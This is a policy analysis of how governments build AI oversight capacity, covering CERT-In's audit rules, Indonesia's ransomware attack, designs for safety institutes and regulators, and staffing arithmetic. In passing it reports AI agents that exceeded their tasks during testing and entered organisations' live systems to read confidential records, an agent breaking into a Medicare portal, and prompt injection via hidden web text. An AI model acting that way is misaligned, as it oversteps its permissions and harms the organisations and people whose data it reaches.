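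India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued auditing guidelines on 4 November 2026 that describe what investigators need from a log. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* reports that organisations must keep security logs for at least 180 days and synchronise the timestamps of all AI components. Organisations must also be able to trace training data, model configurations, prompts and later changes.

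Investigators use timestamps to work out what caused what. Suppose an AI agent sends a command at 10:02:00 and a database deletes a record one second later. If the database's clock is five seconds slow, its log records the deletion at 10:01:56, before the command, and an investigator might wrongly clear the agent.

Keeping logs for 180 days would have been long enough for the Medicare breach in Australia, where OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the agent got in. If logs were kept for only 30 days, the records of the entry would have been deleted by then. But 180 days is too short for auditing a child-welfare score, since a flagged child might enter a protection programme a year later. The agency would have to keep the scores for much longer, which creates a privacy risk.

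Linked databases can also mislead an auditor if some people are missing from them. Suppose the benefits agency stopped payments to 10,000 families, and the auditor can match 9,000 of them to their appeal records by identity number. Of those 9,000, 450 (5%) lost their payments by mistake. Of the other 1,000, who have no usable number, 300 (30%) did. The auditor would report an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 7.5%, and would miss 40% of the mistakes. In the Latin American child-welfare audit, migrant children often lacked a number.

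An auditor can still do useful work with paper records. Checking 200 randomly chosen files at half an hour each takes 100 hours. If 20 contain a wrong decision, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. But this method fails for rare events. Only about 3 in every 1,000 children in the child-welfare data entered the programme, so 200 files would contain less than one case on average. Auditors can also test some software from outside, without government records, by submitting invented applications that differ in one detail.

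The claim that this capacity depends technically on existing digital infrastructure is strongest for studying rare harms and long-term outcomes and for reconstructing particular incidents. A government without linked databases can start with simpler checks.

### Indonesia's National Data Centre

On 20 June 2024, attackers infected Indonesia's Temporary National Data Centre in Surabaya with ransomware, which makes data unreadable until the owner gets a key from the attackers. Fulcrum's *Indonesia's National Data Centre Ransomware Attack* reports that the attack disrupted 282 public services, including immigration and online student registration. The disruption to essential services lasted four to seven days or more.

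The attackers demanded $8 million, which the government refused to pay. The telecoms company Telkom tried to break the encryption while the national cyber agency, BSSN, did forensic work, according to ABC News' *Indonesia says a cyberattack has compromised its data center*. On 3 July the attackers released the key for free.

The government would not have needed the key if it had kept good backups. BSSN's head told parliament that 98% of the government data in one of the two compromised centres had no backup. The communications ministry had backup capacity, but using it was optional, and the minister said agencies had not used it because of tight budgets. When BSSN's head said the main problem was governance, the chair of the parliamentary commission replied, "That's stupidity", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bulk of Indonesian data hit by cyber attack not backed up* (2024).

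Six days after the attack, the government had recovered the data of 44 institutions that had relatively good backups, da Costa (2024) reported. It was still checking another 238. (The total of 282 matches Fulcrum's figure, but Fulcrum counts services and da Costa counts institutions.)

These accounts do not mention any AI system, but the breach shows how weak digital infrastructure would undermine AI oversight. If an immigration office stores its screening software, decision logs and case files in the same centre, one attack can destroy the evidence along with the service. A shared centre makes it easier to link agencies' records, but many agencies can also lose them on the same day. A regularly updated copy elsewhere, which attackers cannot reach from the centre, would greatly reduce this risk.

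At the time of the attack, Indonesia already had a cyber agency (BSSN), a policy for sharing government data and a national e-government system. The president had launched a new programme for digital public services less than a month earlier. Fulcrum blames a habit of putting wider digital access ahead of good governance, and describes the ministry, BSSN and Telkom blaming one another afterwards.

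In March 2026 the Jakarta Corruption Court convicted two former senior ministry officials over procurement for the centre and sentenced them to six and nine years in prison, according to The Star's *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case* (2026). The case was about purchasing and does not explain the missing backups, but an auditor who uses a government data centre also relies on the people who buy and run it.

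### What a CERT knows how to do

A national CERT takes reports of cyber incidents, decides which are urgent, helps victims contain and investigate them, and warns others. In Zee News' *CERT-In Building Robust And Trusted Cyber Defence Architecture*, CERT-In's director general also lists vulnerability assessment, training and the approval of outside auditors among its jobs.

Many AI incidents have none of the features that a CERT relies on when it responds to an intrusion. When a bank reports a strange login, for example, the CERT examines the logs, identifies the tool and internet address the intruder used, and helps the bank shut the intruder out. It then tells other banks to look for the same traces and explains how to close the gap. This works because somebody entered a system without permission, left traces that others can search for, and used a weakness that has a known fix.

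| Incident | Fit with a CERT's methods | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a database | Good | The break-in leaves much the same traces as any other |
| Somebody steals or tampers with a model | Partial | The CERT can trace the access, but AI specialists must test how a tampered model now behaves |
| Hidden text on a web page hijacks an agent | Partial | There is an attacker, but there may be no complete fix |
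| A welfare score wrongly flags one group of people | Poor | Nobody broke in, and the error appears only when someone compares outcomes between groups |
| A medical chatbot gives dangerous advice | Poor | Only a clinician can judge the advice |

In many countries, the most common AI incidents may be ones that a CERT is poorly suited to handle. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, describes harms that need no attacker, such as credit scores that exclude informal workers, automated welfare systems with no appeal, and medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. Orembo, who serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still cause harm where people use it.

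The earlier equation for absorptive capacity gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose a CERT has done 20 units of security work, of which 80% is relevant to a break-in by an AI agent but only 5% to a biased welfare score. With difficulty set at 10, the CERT could use about 80% of an outside report on the break-in and less than 10% of one on the welfare score. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a team can be expert in one kind of AI incident and a beginner in another.

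A CERT also has a duty rota, secure ways to receive reports and contacts across government, all of which are useful for any incident. It could take the first call about a welfare score and pass the case to an office that understands welfare. A small country would then need to staff only one emergency desk, as long as the other office responds to the cases it receives.

### How India and Singapore have used their cyber agencies

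CERT-In has taken on AI work quickly. India's Information Technology Act already gave it the power to issue directions and guidelines on cyber incidents, as the law firm JSA (2026) explains. In April 2026, it warned organisations about attacks that use frontier models and told them to treat critical new flaws in widely used software as exploitable within hours, according to The Indian Express' *CERT-In outlines safeguards for Indian orgs, MSMEs*.

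In October, CERT-In reported that AI developers had told it about agents that went beyond their tasks during testing and entered the live systems of Indian organisations, where they read confidential records. None of the organisations had noticed. The weaknesses were familiar, such as passwords left in public code and cloud accounts with too many permissions, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert*. CERT-In's alert also described criminals who used AI tools to cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours.

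CERT-In had the right skills for these incidents because the remedies were mostly ordinary security measures. It asked organisations to replace exposed passwords and close unused connections. It also asked AI developers to notify it promptly whenever an agent accesses a real system, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*.

The November guidelines go further by requiring AI audits in nine areas, including bias and fairness, and explainability (how far people can understand why a system produced a result). Aryan reports in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* that these audits apply to every risk class. But the risk class determines how deep, frequent and independent the audit must be. The class depends on the consequences of a security breach, the system's autonomy, the data involved and whether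 the damage is reversible. A scoring system that treats people unfairly could therefore get a light audit if a breach would do little damage and an official signs off each decision.

Organisations must report AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, but a biased score is not normally a security incident. The six hours also begin only when an organisation notices the incident, and none of the victims in the October alert did. It is too early to know whether auditors who are used to checking passwords and networks will do the fairness checks well.

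Singapore has divided the work between agencies. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published draft guidance in October 2025 on securing AI agents, while the media and telecoms regulator, IMDA, provided tools for testing AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI, prepare for post-quantum era*. In May 2026, CSA's chief executive wrote to the boards of companies that run critical infrastructure, asking them to review whether their defences still worked against frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *CSA*.

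Singapore's work on AI safety overlaps with its work on cybersecurity. In October 2026, IMDA announced a task force of more than 20 experts and industry leaders on AI-enabled cyber threats to telecoms and media. It also released a kit for testing AI agents, which draws on work by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* says testers should examine an agent's whole path, including the tools it used, the information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. Testers do this partly by analysing logs, which cybersecurity staff already know how to do.

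Both countries still depend on developers for information. Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, asked the big AI companies to report incidents in real time and described the talks as a work in progress, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (2026). Singapore does not require developers to give it access to models, because the government thinks a rigid rule might make them less cooperative. Its agencies had received no reports of attacks by rogue AI agents by early October, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. The Indian cases suggest this is only weak evidence that no attack took place.

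### Data protection authorities and digital agencies

A data protection authority is better suited to some of the harms that a CERT cannot handle. Its staff deal with complaints from individuals, and it can often require an organisation to show how it uses personal data. This would help with a credit score based on data that the lender had no right to use. It would help less if the lender used accurate data lawfully but the score still predicted badly for informal workers.

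A government's digital agency usually knows which systems ministries run, who supplied them and where the records are, which could save an auditor months. But the agency may have built or bought the system being audited, and its managers may not welcome a finding that the system should be switched off. In Indonesia, the communications ministry had to explain the failure of the data centre it provided.

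### Africa's incident response teams

Africa offers a test of whether AI oversight grows out of cybersecurity by itself. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found that the continent had computer incident response teams but no dedicated AI safety institute or office. They suggest using existing laws as starting points, since 36 of the 54 countries had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. (The later count of 44 data protection laws covers the African Union's 55 members.)

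Several organisations have since announced something similar to an AI safety institute:

- The University of Cape Town launched an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in September 2025. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) describes a three-year programme of research, training and policy work, but it is a university body.
- South Africa's draft AI policy proposed a National AI Safety Institute as one of five new bodies, according to explain.co.za's *Mzansi's draft AI policy is being reworked* (2026). The government formally withdrew the draft in June 2026 after journalists found that it cited fictitious academic journals, as ITWeb (2026) reports.
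- Kenya said in September 2026 that it was working with countries including Australia and the United Kingdom on a declaration about AI safety. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* does not mention an institute.
- Eswatini's national standards authority and a partner organisation, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October 2026.

The 2025 finding is no longer strictly true because of the centre in Eswatini, but The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* describes the centre's testing laboratory as a proposal. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the centre will first work on the standards authority's own operations, and that any certification of AI systems must wait for tested methods, qualified staff and accreditation. None of the four initiatives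 is a government institute that already tests AI models.

None of the four appears to have grown out of an incident response team, either. Of the two that have opened, one belongs to a university and the other to a standards authority. A CERT might still be able to do the work, since African governments may not have asked their CERTs to try, or may not have funded them to do it. CERT-In's recent work suggests that a team with legal powers and staff can expand into AI, at least where the incident is a break-in.

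National AI strategies have spread much faster than testing bodies. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 African countries that had adopted a strategy by April 2026, but it also lists one of them, Lesotho, as still developing its strategy.

### Do good digital governments oversee AI well?

The African figures are also relevant to the claim that digital government and AI oversight go together. Segun and colleagues report that researchers found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. If 39 of the continent's 54 countries had cybersecurity laws, at least 26 of these 41 did, because only 13 countries were outside the study. So at least 15 countries had a cybersecurity law but no recorded work on AI safety. The two counts come from slightly different dates, and the researchers may have missed some activity, but a cybersecurity law clearly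 doesn't guarantee AI oversight.

Individual countries show similar gaps. Bangladesh has a working government incident response team and improving e-government scores, but Sultana and colleagues point to gaps in its algorithmic accountability and its safeguards for citizens. Estonia ranks fifth on the IMF's AI preparedness index, yet the European Commission had to press it to set up AI supervision. Digital infrastructure and evaluation capacity could still be fairly highly correlated across all countries, despite a few exceptions like these.

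Even a high correlation would not show that AI oversight depends on digital government, because rich countries with capable civil services tend to be better at both. Some indexes also overlap in what they measure. The Government AI Readiness Index, for example, includes data and infrastructure in its score, so it would correlate with a digital-government index partly because both use similar information.

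Statisticians can estimate how much of a correlation remains once they allow for a common cause:

r(DA, given S) = (r(DA) − r(DS) × r(AS)) ÷ √((1 − r(DS)²) × (1 − r(AS)²))

- D is a country's score for digital government.
- A is its score for AI oversight.
- S is its general state capacity.
- r is the correlation between the two scores in brackets.

Suppose state capacity correlates at 0.8 with digital government and at 0.7 with AI oversight. Digital government and AI oversight would then correlate at 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) even if state capacity were their only connection. If researchers observed a correlation of 0.70, controlling for state capacity would leave a partial correlation of about 0.33. That could still have another cause, such as a donor that funds both kinds of work in the same countries.

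A comparison within one country would be more informative. Suppose some agencies join a data exchange system this year and others join two years later. If the share of audit findings that agencies fix rises from 20% to 45% in the early group, and from 20% to 30% in the group still waiting, the system may account for about 15 points of the early group's 25-point gain. Researchers would have to check that the early group was not already improving faster before it joined.

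### Can a country leap ahead?

If old systems hold governments back, countries with few of them might have an advantage. Mohamed Shareef, a former minister of state in the Maldives who led development of its digital public infrastructure, makes this case in GovInsider's *Everyone is betting on leapfrogging AI*. He accepts that poorer countries probably cannot leap ahead in computing. Mobile money spread quickly in Africa because there was little banking infrastructure to replace, but AI needs chips and electricity that few countries control. Kazakhstan's supercomputer project, for example, had to wait for an American export licence.

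Shareef argues that governance is different. A country building its identity and payment systems today has no decades-old databases to connect and can choose open designs from the start. He cites Rwanda, which launched a state-owned payment system on open-source software in early 2025 and is introducing a digital identity that also covers refugees and stateless people. Countries without an AI industry also have no domestic companies to protect when they negotiate international rules.

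Asked whether developing countries could repeat the mobile money leap with AI, World Bank president Ajay Banga answered, "I'm not certain that is completely clear to me." As Shareef quotes him, Banga was concerned about computing power and electricity, so his doubt does not directly contradict the argument about governance.

But some kinds of governance also need computing power. Segun and colleagues note that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, and that this shortage makes it difficult to run complex evaluations of frontier models. Auditing a welfare score takes much less computing power, and an ordinary laptop can usually handle the statistics. A country with little computing power could therefore lead in auditing its own public systems but still depend on others to test frontier models.

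Old systems cause problems, as the Medicare portal that OpenAI's agent broke into did. But an old system may also contain records of years of decisions and outcomes, which an auditor needs to find out whether a new model works. A country that starts from nothing has to collect those records first.

New systems also create new things to oversee. If a clerk wrongly marks someone as dead in a paper register, one office may turn that person away. If the register feeds a national data exchange, the same mistake could stop a pension, health insurance and a bank account within a day. The number of possible connections also grows faster than the number of systems, since 5 systems can form 10 pairs and 20 can form 190. Orembo's list of harms includes a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse, and a government could build such a programme on excellent open software.

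Rwanda's experience fits this more cautious view. Its payment and digital identity systems are evidence of progress in digital infrastructure but not in AI oversight. According to Chowdhury and Das, its promised Responsible AI Office had not opened by April 2026. Shareef's point about having no industry to protect is also incomplete, because a government that runs its own AI systems has its own interests to protect.

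In *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), the Tony Blair Institute expects poorer countries to benefit from having fewer old systems, though it wants them to build registries and secure data exchange first. It advises them not to regulate technologies that nobody has deployed yet, but also calls for early, proportionate rules. Governments could reconcile the two by attaching oversight requirements to each system when they buy it.

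A country that digitises late could gain the most by building record-keeping into its new systems from the start. A new benefits system, for example, could save the facts it used, the model version, the score, the official's decision and the result of any appeal. At 2 kilobytes per decision, a million decisions a month would take up about 2 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store and copy to a second location. A government could also add these records to an old system, but it could not recover past scores and model versions that nobody saved.

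## Should the capacity sit in a separate body?

Records like these are useful only if somebody can analyse them, and most governments have few people who can. A government can gather these specialists in a new body or spread them across its existing ministries and regulators. It also has to decide who can act on the findings, since the people who test a system don't need to have the power to stop it.

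### Five designs

The United Kingdom put its specialists in a dedicated institute inside a ministry. AISI has about 200 staff and two leaders of equal rank, one for research and one for policy, national security and operations, according to the AI Security Institute's job advertisement, *Director AISI*. It belonged to DSIT until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished that department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* states that AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, while a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office would lead AI strategy. In September, AISI's Jade Leung became its vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

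The United States put its original AI safety institute, which became CAISI, inside NIST (Kore and Dhawan, *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*). NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. This suits turning a one-off test into a method that others can repeat. But a finding has to pass through NIST and then the Commerce Department before it reaches the White House, unless someone bypasses them.

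India chose a hub with partners. In January 2025 its government announced an AI safety institute in which a small central office sets priorities and universities and other partners do most of the research. The national AI programme had already funded university projects on bias and algorithm auditing. The government's guidelines of November 2025 leave enforcement with existing regulators and expect the institute to advise them. The hub can draw on professors who would never join the civil service and on specialist knowledge, such as a medical school's knowledge of medicine. But professors also have students and papers to attend to, so the hub can't count on them being available at the weekend. A developer may also hesitate to share an unreleased model with several campuses.

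Spain created a supervisory agency, AESIA, whose statute the government approved in August 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. Under the Act, a supervisor can demand documents, order changes and impose fines without first persuading a minister. But a draft law of March 2025 would give some of the work to other bodies, with the data protection authority supervising biometric systems and the central bank supervising credit scoring.

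The last design gives AI duties to existing regulators, and the United Kingdom uses this one too. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation?*, two ministries, DSIT and DBT, asked 19 regulators, from civil aviation to pensions, to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on it every year.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Britain's financial regulators, has gone further by testing AI systems together with the firms that want to use them. It examines the model, where the firm will use it, the human checks, and the controls on inputs and outputs. After a discovery phase, it checks the firm's own testing framework and then tests the system. The FCA relies on existing rules for this work. Although it is a large regulator that knows its sector well, it gets some of the technical skill from an outside company, Advai, which is its testing partner.

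| Design | Scarce specialists | Access to developers | Knowledge of the sector | Legal power | Path to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute in a ministry (UK) | Strong | Good but voluntary | Strong on security, weak elsewhere | None | Short |
| Unit in a standards body (US) | Strong but few | Good but voluntary | Weak outside technology | None | Long |
| Hub with partners (India) | On loan from universities | Voluntary | Good where a partner has it | None | Long |
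| Supervisory agency (Spain) | Has to recruit its own | By law, within its remit | Has to build it | Orders and fines | Short, since it decides itself |
| Existing regulators (UK finance) | Few | Through the firms they regulate | Strong | Strong over those firms | Short within the sector |

The Indian and Spanish rows describe how each body is likely to perform given its design, because neither has much of a public record yet. No design does well on all five tests. The bodies with the most specialists lack legal power, which belongs instead to bodies that have to find specialists. The EU tried to combine expertise with legal power by putting a safety unit inside the AI Office, which also enforces the law, but that unit is still small.

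### Twelve specialists and six regulators

Suppose a country has six regulators, covering medicines, finance, transport, energy, telecoms and data protection, and twelve specialists who can test AI systems. It could place two specialists in each regulator.

That arrangement cannot provide cover around the clock. Someone who works 220 eight-hour days a year covers 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one post needs about five people, and two specialists cover only 40% of the hours. Six separate rotas would need 30 people, whereas a shared pool of twelve could put five on one rota and have seven left for planned work.

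A cheaper option is to have specialists on call from home overnight. If a regulator had two specialists, each would be on call for 26 weeks a year, and nobody could cover if one was ill while the other was on holiday. In a pool of twelve, each would be on call for four or five weeks a year.

A pool also copes better with resignations. If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, a regulator with two has a 4% chance of losing both. The chance that at least one of the six regulators loses both is 1 − 0.96⁶, or about 22%. The pool would probably lose two or three people, but those who stayed could train the replacements.

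Pooled staff know less about each sector. Two specialists in the medicines regulator would together spend 440 days a year on medical software. The seven pool members not on the rota have 1,540 days between them, or about 257 for each regulator, and whoever responds to an incident may have spent the previous month on a bank. If a hospital's triage software starts to rank chest pain too low, that person can confirm that the rankings have changed, but someone with two years' experience of medical software might also know which other hospitals use the same version and whether they can manage without it.

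The pool has no standing authority either. Its duty specialist may recognise the fault at two in the morning, but only the medicines regulator can order hospitals to stop using the software. If nobody at the regulator answers the phone, the early diagnosis leads to no action. Each regulator therefore needs a duty official who can sign an order, though that official doesn't have to be an AI specialist.

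A compromise is to put one specialist in each regulator and six in the pool.

| Arrangement | Cover | Specialist days for each regulator | Specialists who stay in one sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in each regulator | Office hours | 440 | 12 |
| Twelve in a pool | All hours | About 257 | 0 |
| Six in regulators, six in a pool | All hours | About 257 | 6 |

The last two rows have the same number of days because both put five people on the rota. The compromise makes better use of the remaining seven by leaving six of them in one sector. Its weakness is that the pool is small enough for two resignations to leave four people for a rota that needs five, so the regulators would have to agree in advance to lend someone.

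### The case for a separate body

Supporters of separate bodies point first to pay and hiring. The AI Security Institute says on its careers page that technical staff receive a "technical talent allowance" on top of their base salary. British civil service jobs normally require open competition, but the institute got permission to hire faster. AI companies normally take a recruit from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

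The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, agreed to a pilot that let AISI recruit a few people without open competition. It limited the types of role and required technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored how AISI used the permission, then expanded it.

The Civil Service Commission has since extended this approach to other organisations, which weakens the argument. Special hiring needs permission and a budget, and a regulator could have both. Kore and Dhawan list other methods that do not need a separate body, including joint appointments with universities and research sabbaticals from industry. A large team may still attract specialists who would not join a team of two, because specialists like to work with colleagues who understand their work.

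A better argument for separation is that companies may share more with a tester that cannot fine them, which Kore and Dhawan give as a reason why institutes can work closely with developers. This favours keeping testers apart from enforcers, wherever the testers are housed. However, some critics fear that a government could use a friendly institute as an excuse to delay regulation. Companies' goodwill can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the tester, as it did when the White House asked companies to keep models from AISI.

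Independence is another argument for a separate body, but a separate name and office do not guarantee it. AISI has no statute of its own, and a prime minister moved it between departments within days of taking office. It now sits in the Cabinet Office, which is also responsible for getting civil servants to adopt AI. An official there who wants to launch a new system soon may not welcome an AISI report on the system's flaws.

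The move seems to have given AISI a very short path to a decision. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham about the risk that AI will improve itself without human direction, and his office published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). AISI told him that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

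Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI can evidently deliver bad news and get a response within a day. But the letter was about AI in general, and setting up a committee is easy. A finding against one popular product would be a harder test of whether AISI can get a response.

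Creating and moving public bodies is also expensive. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, estimates that each new department costs at least £15 million upfront and much more in lost productivity, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. DSIT lasted three years, although the Institute for Government had considered it one of the few well-planned departments. A small institute would cost less to set up than a department, but losing staff would harm it more.

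### Do safety institutes ignore deployed systems?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard object that the new institutes study the wrong thing. They say the institutes' mandates cover only the safety of frontier models, in areas such as biological and cyber risk, loss of control and election interference. According to them, no institute monitors AI systems after deployment or measures how those systems affect the people they score.

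The claim about monitoring is too broad. The AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before and after launch, and it has a research programme on keeping society resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. Under the American guidance of October 2026, CAISI is one of two bodies that should receive reports of incidents involving AI agents. Australia's institute took part in the review of the Medicare breach. The EU's AI Office, which belongs to the same international network, has asked companies how they monitor models on the market.

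The claim about people is much stronger, at least for Britain. All of those examples concern frontier models and the agents that run on them, not whether a welfare agency's software flags the wrong families. eWeek reports that when AISI opened in 2023, its stated aim was to explore all the risks of AI, including "social harms like bias and misinformation". In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, narrowed that aim. "They are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination," he said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Kore and Dhawan add that AISI removed mentions of "unequal outcomes" from its public materials. The criticism therefore fits AISI better now than in 2023.

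Peter Kyle's reason was that AISI's staff are scientists and should not act as politicians. Deciding which differences between groups are unjust is partly political, but measuring those differences is not. For example, the auditors of the Latin American child-welfare model could calculate how much more often it marked citizens than foreign children as high risk without deciding whether that was fair.

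In Britain, AISI can leave this work to the data protection authority, sector regulators, courts and public audit office. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that in much of the Global South, an institute for frontier models may be the only layer of oversight. Other countries are treating AISI as a model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), but a government with no AI developers and a dozen welfare algorithms needs the other parts of the British system more.

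Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to widen AISI's mandate again, so that it helps set the testing requirements for AI that the government buys, especially for critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would then certify private firms to do the tests. They accept that this would take a political decision, and they warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. Under their plan AISI would mostly write requirements, which is probably the only way a team of that size could influence hundreds of purchases.

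### A parallel bureaucracy

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not want new offices to take over the evaluation of deployed systems either. They think AI evaluation should become one more tool in the evaluation work that aid agencies and their partners already do, rather than a "parallel bureaucracy". For decades, these organisations have measured whether programmes work by comparing participants with similar people who did not take part.

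An invented example shows what separate teams could miss. A health ministry gives some clinics software that identifies urgent patients. The software identifies 80% of them, while nurses in the other clinics identify 50%. But the software raises so many alarms that, within an hour, staff reach only half of the urgent patients it identifies, compared with 70% of those the nurses identify in the other clinics.

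| | Urgent patients identified | Share of those seen within an hour | Urgent patients identified and seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the software | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Without it | 50% | 70% | 35% |

An AI team that tested only the software would report an improvement of 30 percentage points. A team that measured only the result for patients would report five points and might blame the software, although the clinics mainly need more staff or fewer false alarms. A single team with both figures could tell the minister what to fix, and it would ask the clinics for their records only once.

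The argument has limits. An impact study can take a year or more, and the vendor may update the software several times before it ends. Comparing clinics would not reveal that a hacker could change the rankings, and nobody can run such a comparison during an emergency. The argument is convincing for public services and development projects, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard are writing about, but it does not help a government decide who should test a frontier model before release.

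### A country of 89,000 people

A separate body may not be feasible for a very small state. The Cayman Islands have 89,000 people, a small civil service and no AI regulator. In *When the framework doesn't fit*, Deasey-Weinstein, who leads the AI strand of the islands' digital strategy, calls a standalone regulator illogical at that scale and wants to equip existing bodies instead. The financial regulator already works with risk-based rules, and the Ombudsman handles compliance across borders.

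At AISI's ratio of staff to population, the islands would have about a quarter of one employee. A single rota of five would be equivalent, relative to population, to nearly 3,900 people in the United Kingdom. A model takes as long to test for 89,000 people as for 69 million, so the work does not shrink with the population.

A small state can make decisions quickly. Deasey-Weinstein says the islands can get every relevant decision-maker into one room and try out an approach within months. That would be hard with 19 regulators. But this claim comes from someone responsible for carrying out the plan, which has no published results yet. The plan also leaves open where the technical skill will come from. Deasey-Weinstein is building a network of foreign advisers, who can explain a finding but cannot act on it.

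In larger countries, existing regulators can be slow even when they have knowledge and power. Computer Weekly reports that British MPs accused the country's financial regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed the public to potentially serious harm. Existing regulators also leave gaps between them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's cross-house Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes a fragmented system. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, adds that no regulator can test an AI system before release or block it.

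The committee wants a single AI regulator that would also be the central contact for anyone worried about how an organisation uses AI. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the regulator could set codes of practice and impose penalties. A central contact would help someone who has lost a benefit and does not know which of several offices to call. The regulator would still have to learn about medicines, banking and aviation, or consult people who already know these fields.

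### A central team for regulators that keep their powers

The staffing example suggests a mixed arrangement, in which a central technical team serves regulators that keep their legal powers. France has had a small team of this kind, PEReN, since 2020. Its data scientists help regulators such as the competition and data protection authorities examine online platforms, and those authorities still make the decisions. In 2025 France made PEReN one of four members of its national institute for evaluating AI, so some of the same specialists can work on advanced models and on a regulator's cases. India's guidelines describe a similar relationship between its institute and its regulators.

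Britain has done something like this without a formal arrangement. In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the finance ministry jointly warned financial firms that frontier models were already better than a skilled practitioner at cyberattacks, and told them to strengthen their governance and their oversight of suppliers. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) reports the warning and connects it with British tests of frontier models. The financial authorities can tell a bank what to do, which AISI cannot. This is encouraging, although a warning is the easiest kind of action and nobody has published what the firms did in response.

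The House of Commons committee that examined AI safety in November wants a similar division for frontier models. AISI would supply evidence to ministers, and a separate new regulator would enforce the limits ministers set. That regulator could pause dangerous training, suspend services and require developers to have their safety claims independently verified, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Frontier models are a reasonable exception to the rule of using existing regulators, because no British regulator is responsible for the safety of training a model. The data protection authority's powers over training cover only the use of personal data. By contrast, a welfare score or a medical device usually already has a responsible authority.

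Countries that adopt the mixed answer will have to decide whose work comes first. AISI already answers to a prime minister who wants it to draft international standards, help other countries and evaluate companies' models. If it also had to serve the 19 regulators, dividing its 100 or so technical staff among them would give each regulator about five people and leave nobody to test frontier models. When requests conflict, the regulators would probably have to wait most of the time, because a request from a pensions regulator is easier to postpone than one from the prime minister.

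A written agreement could protect each regulator's share of the specialists' time. In the country with twelve specialists, the seven who are not on the rota have a combined 1,540 working days a year. The government could guarantee each of the six regulators 150 of those days, which no minister could take away. That would leave 640 days for whichever regulator had the most urgent problem.

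## Can a country rely on evaluations and response done elsewhere?

A government that cannot staff even a small central team can try to use work done abroad. Companies sell the same models in dozens of countries, so it would be wasteful for every government to repeat every test. But foreign testers choose the risks, languages and model versions that matter to them, and they cannot decide what another government does with the results.

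| What a country can get from abroad | What it still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Test methods and software | People who choose the risks and speak the languages |
| Test results | Somebody who can tell whether they apply to the systems in use at home |
| Incident alerts | A contact point that staff watch, and a list of who uses the affected system |
| Trained staff on loan | Local records, and an official for them to report to |

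A country cannot get legal authority from abroad. A British tester may show that a triage program is faulty, but only Kenyan officials can order a Kenyan hospital to switch it off. Knowledge of local languages is also hard to get from abroad, because few foreign testers have it.

A country also has to decide for itself what to do about a test result, even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose a test shows that the triage program ranks 4% of urgent patients too low. A hospital with plenty of nurses might switch it off that day. A clinic where one nurse sees 200 patients might overlook more than 4% of urgent cases without the program, and could sensibly keep it and warn the staff.

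### A joint test in nine languages

The main group for sharing this work is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only one outside the high-income group.

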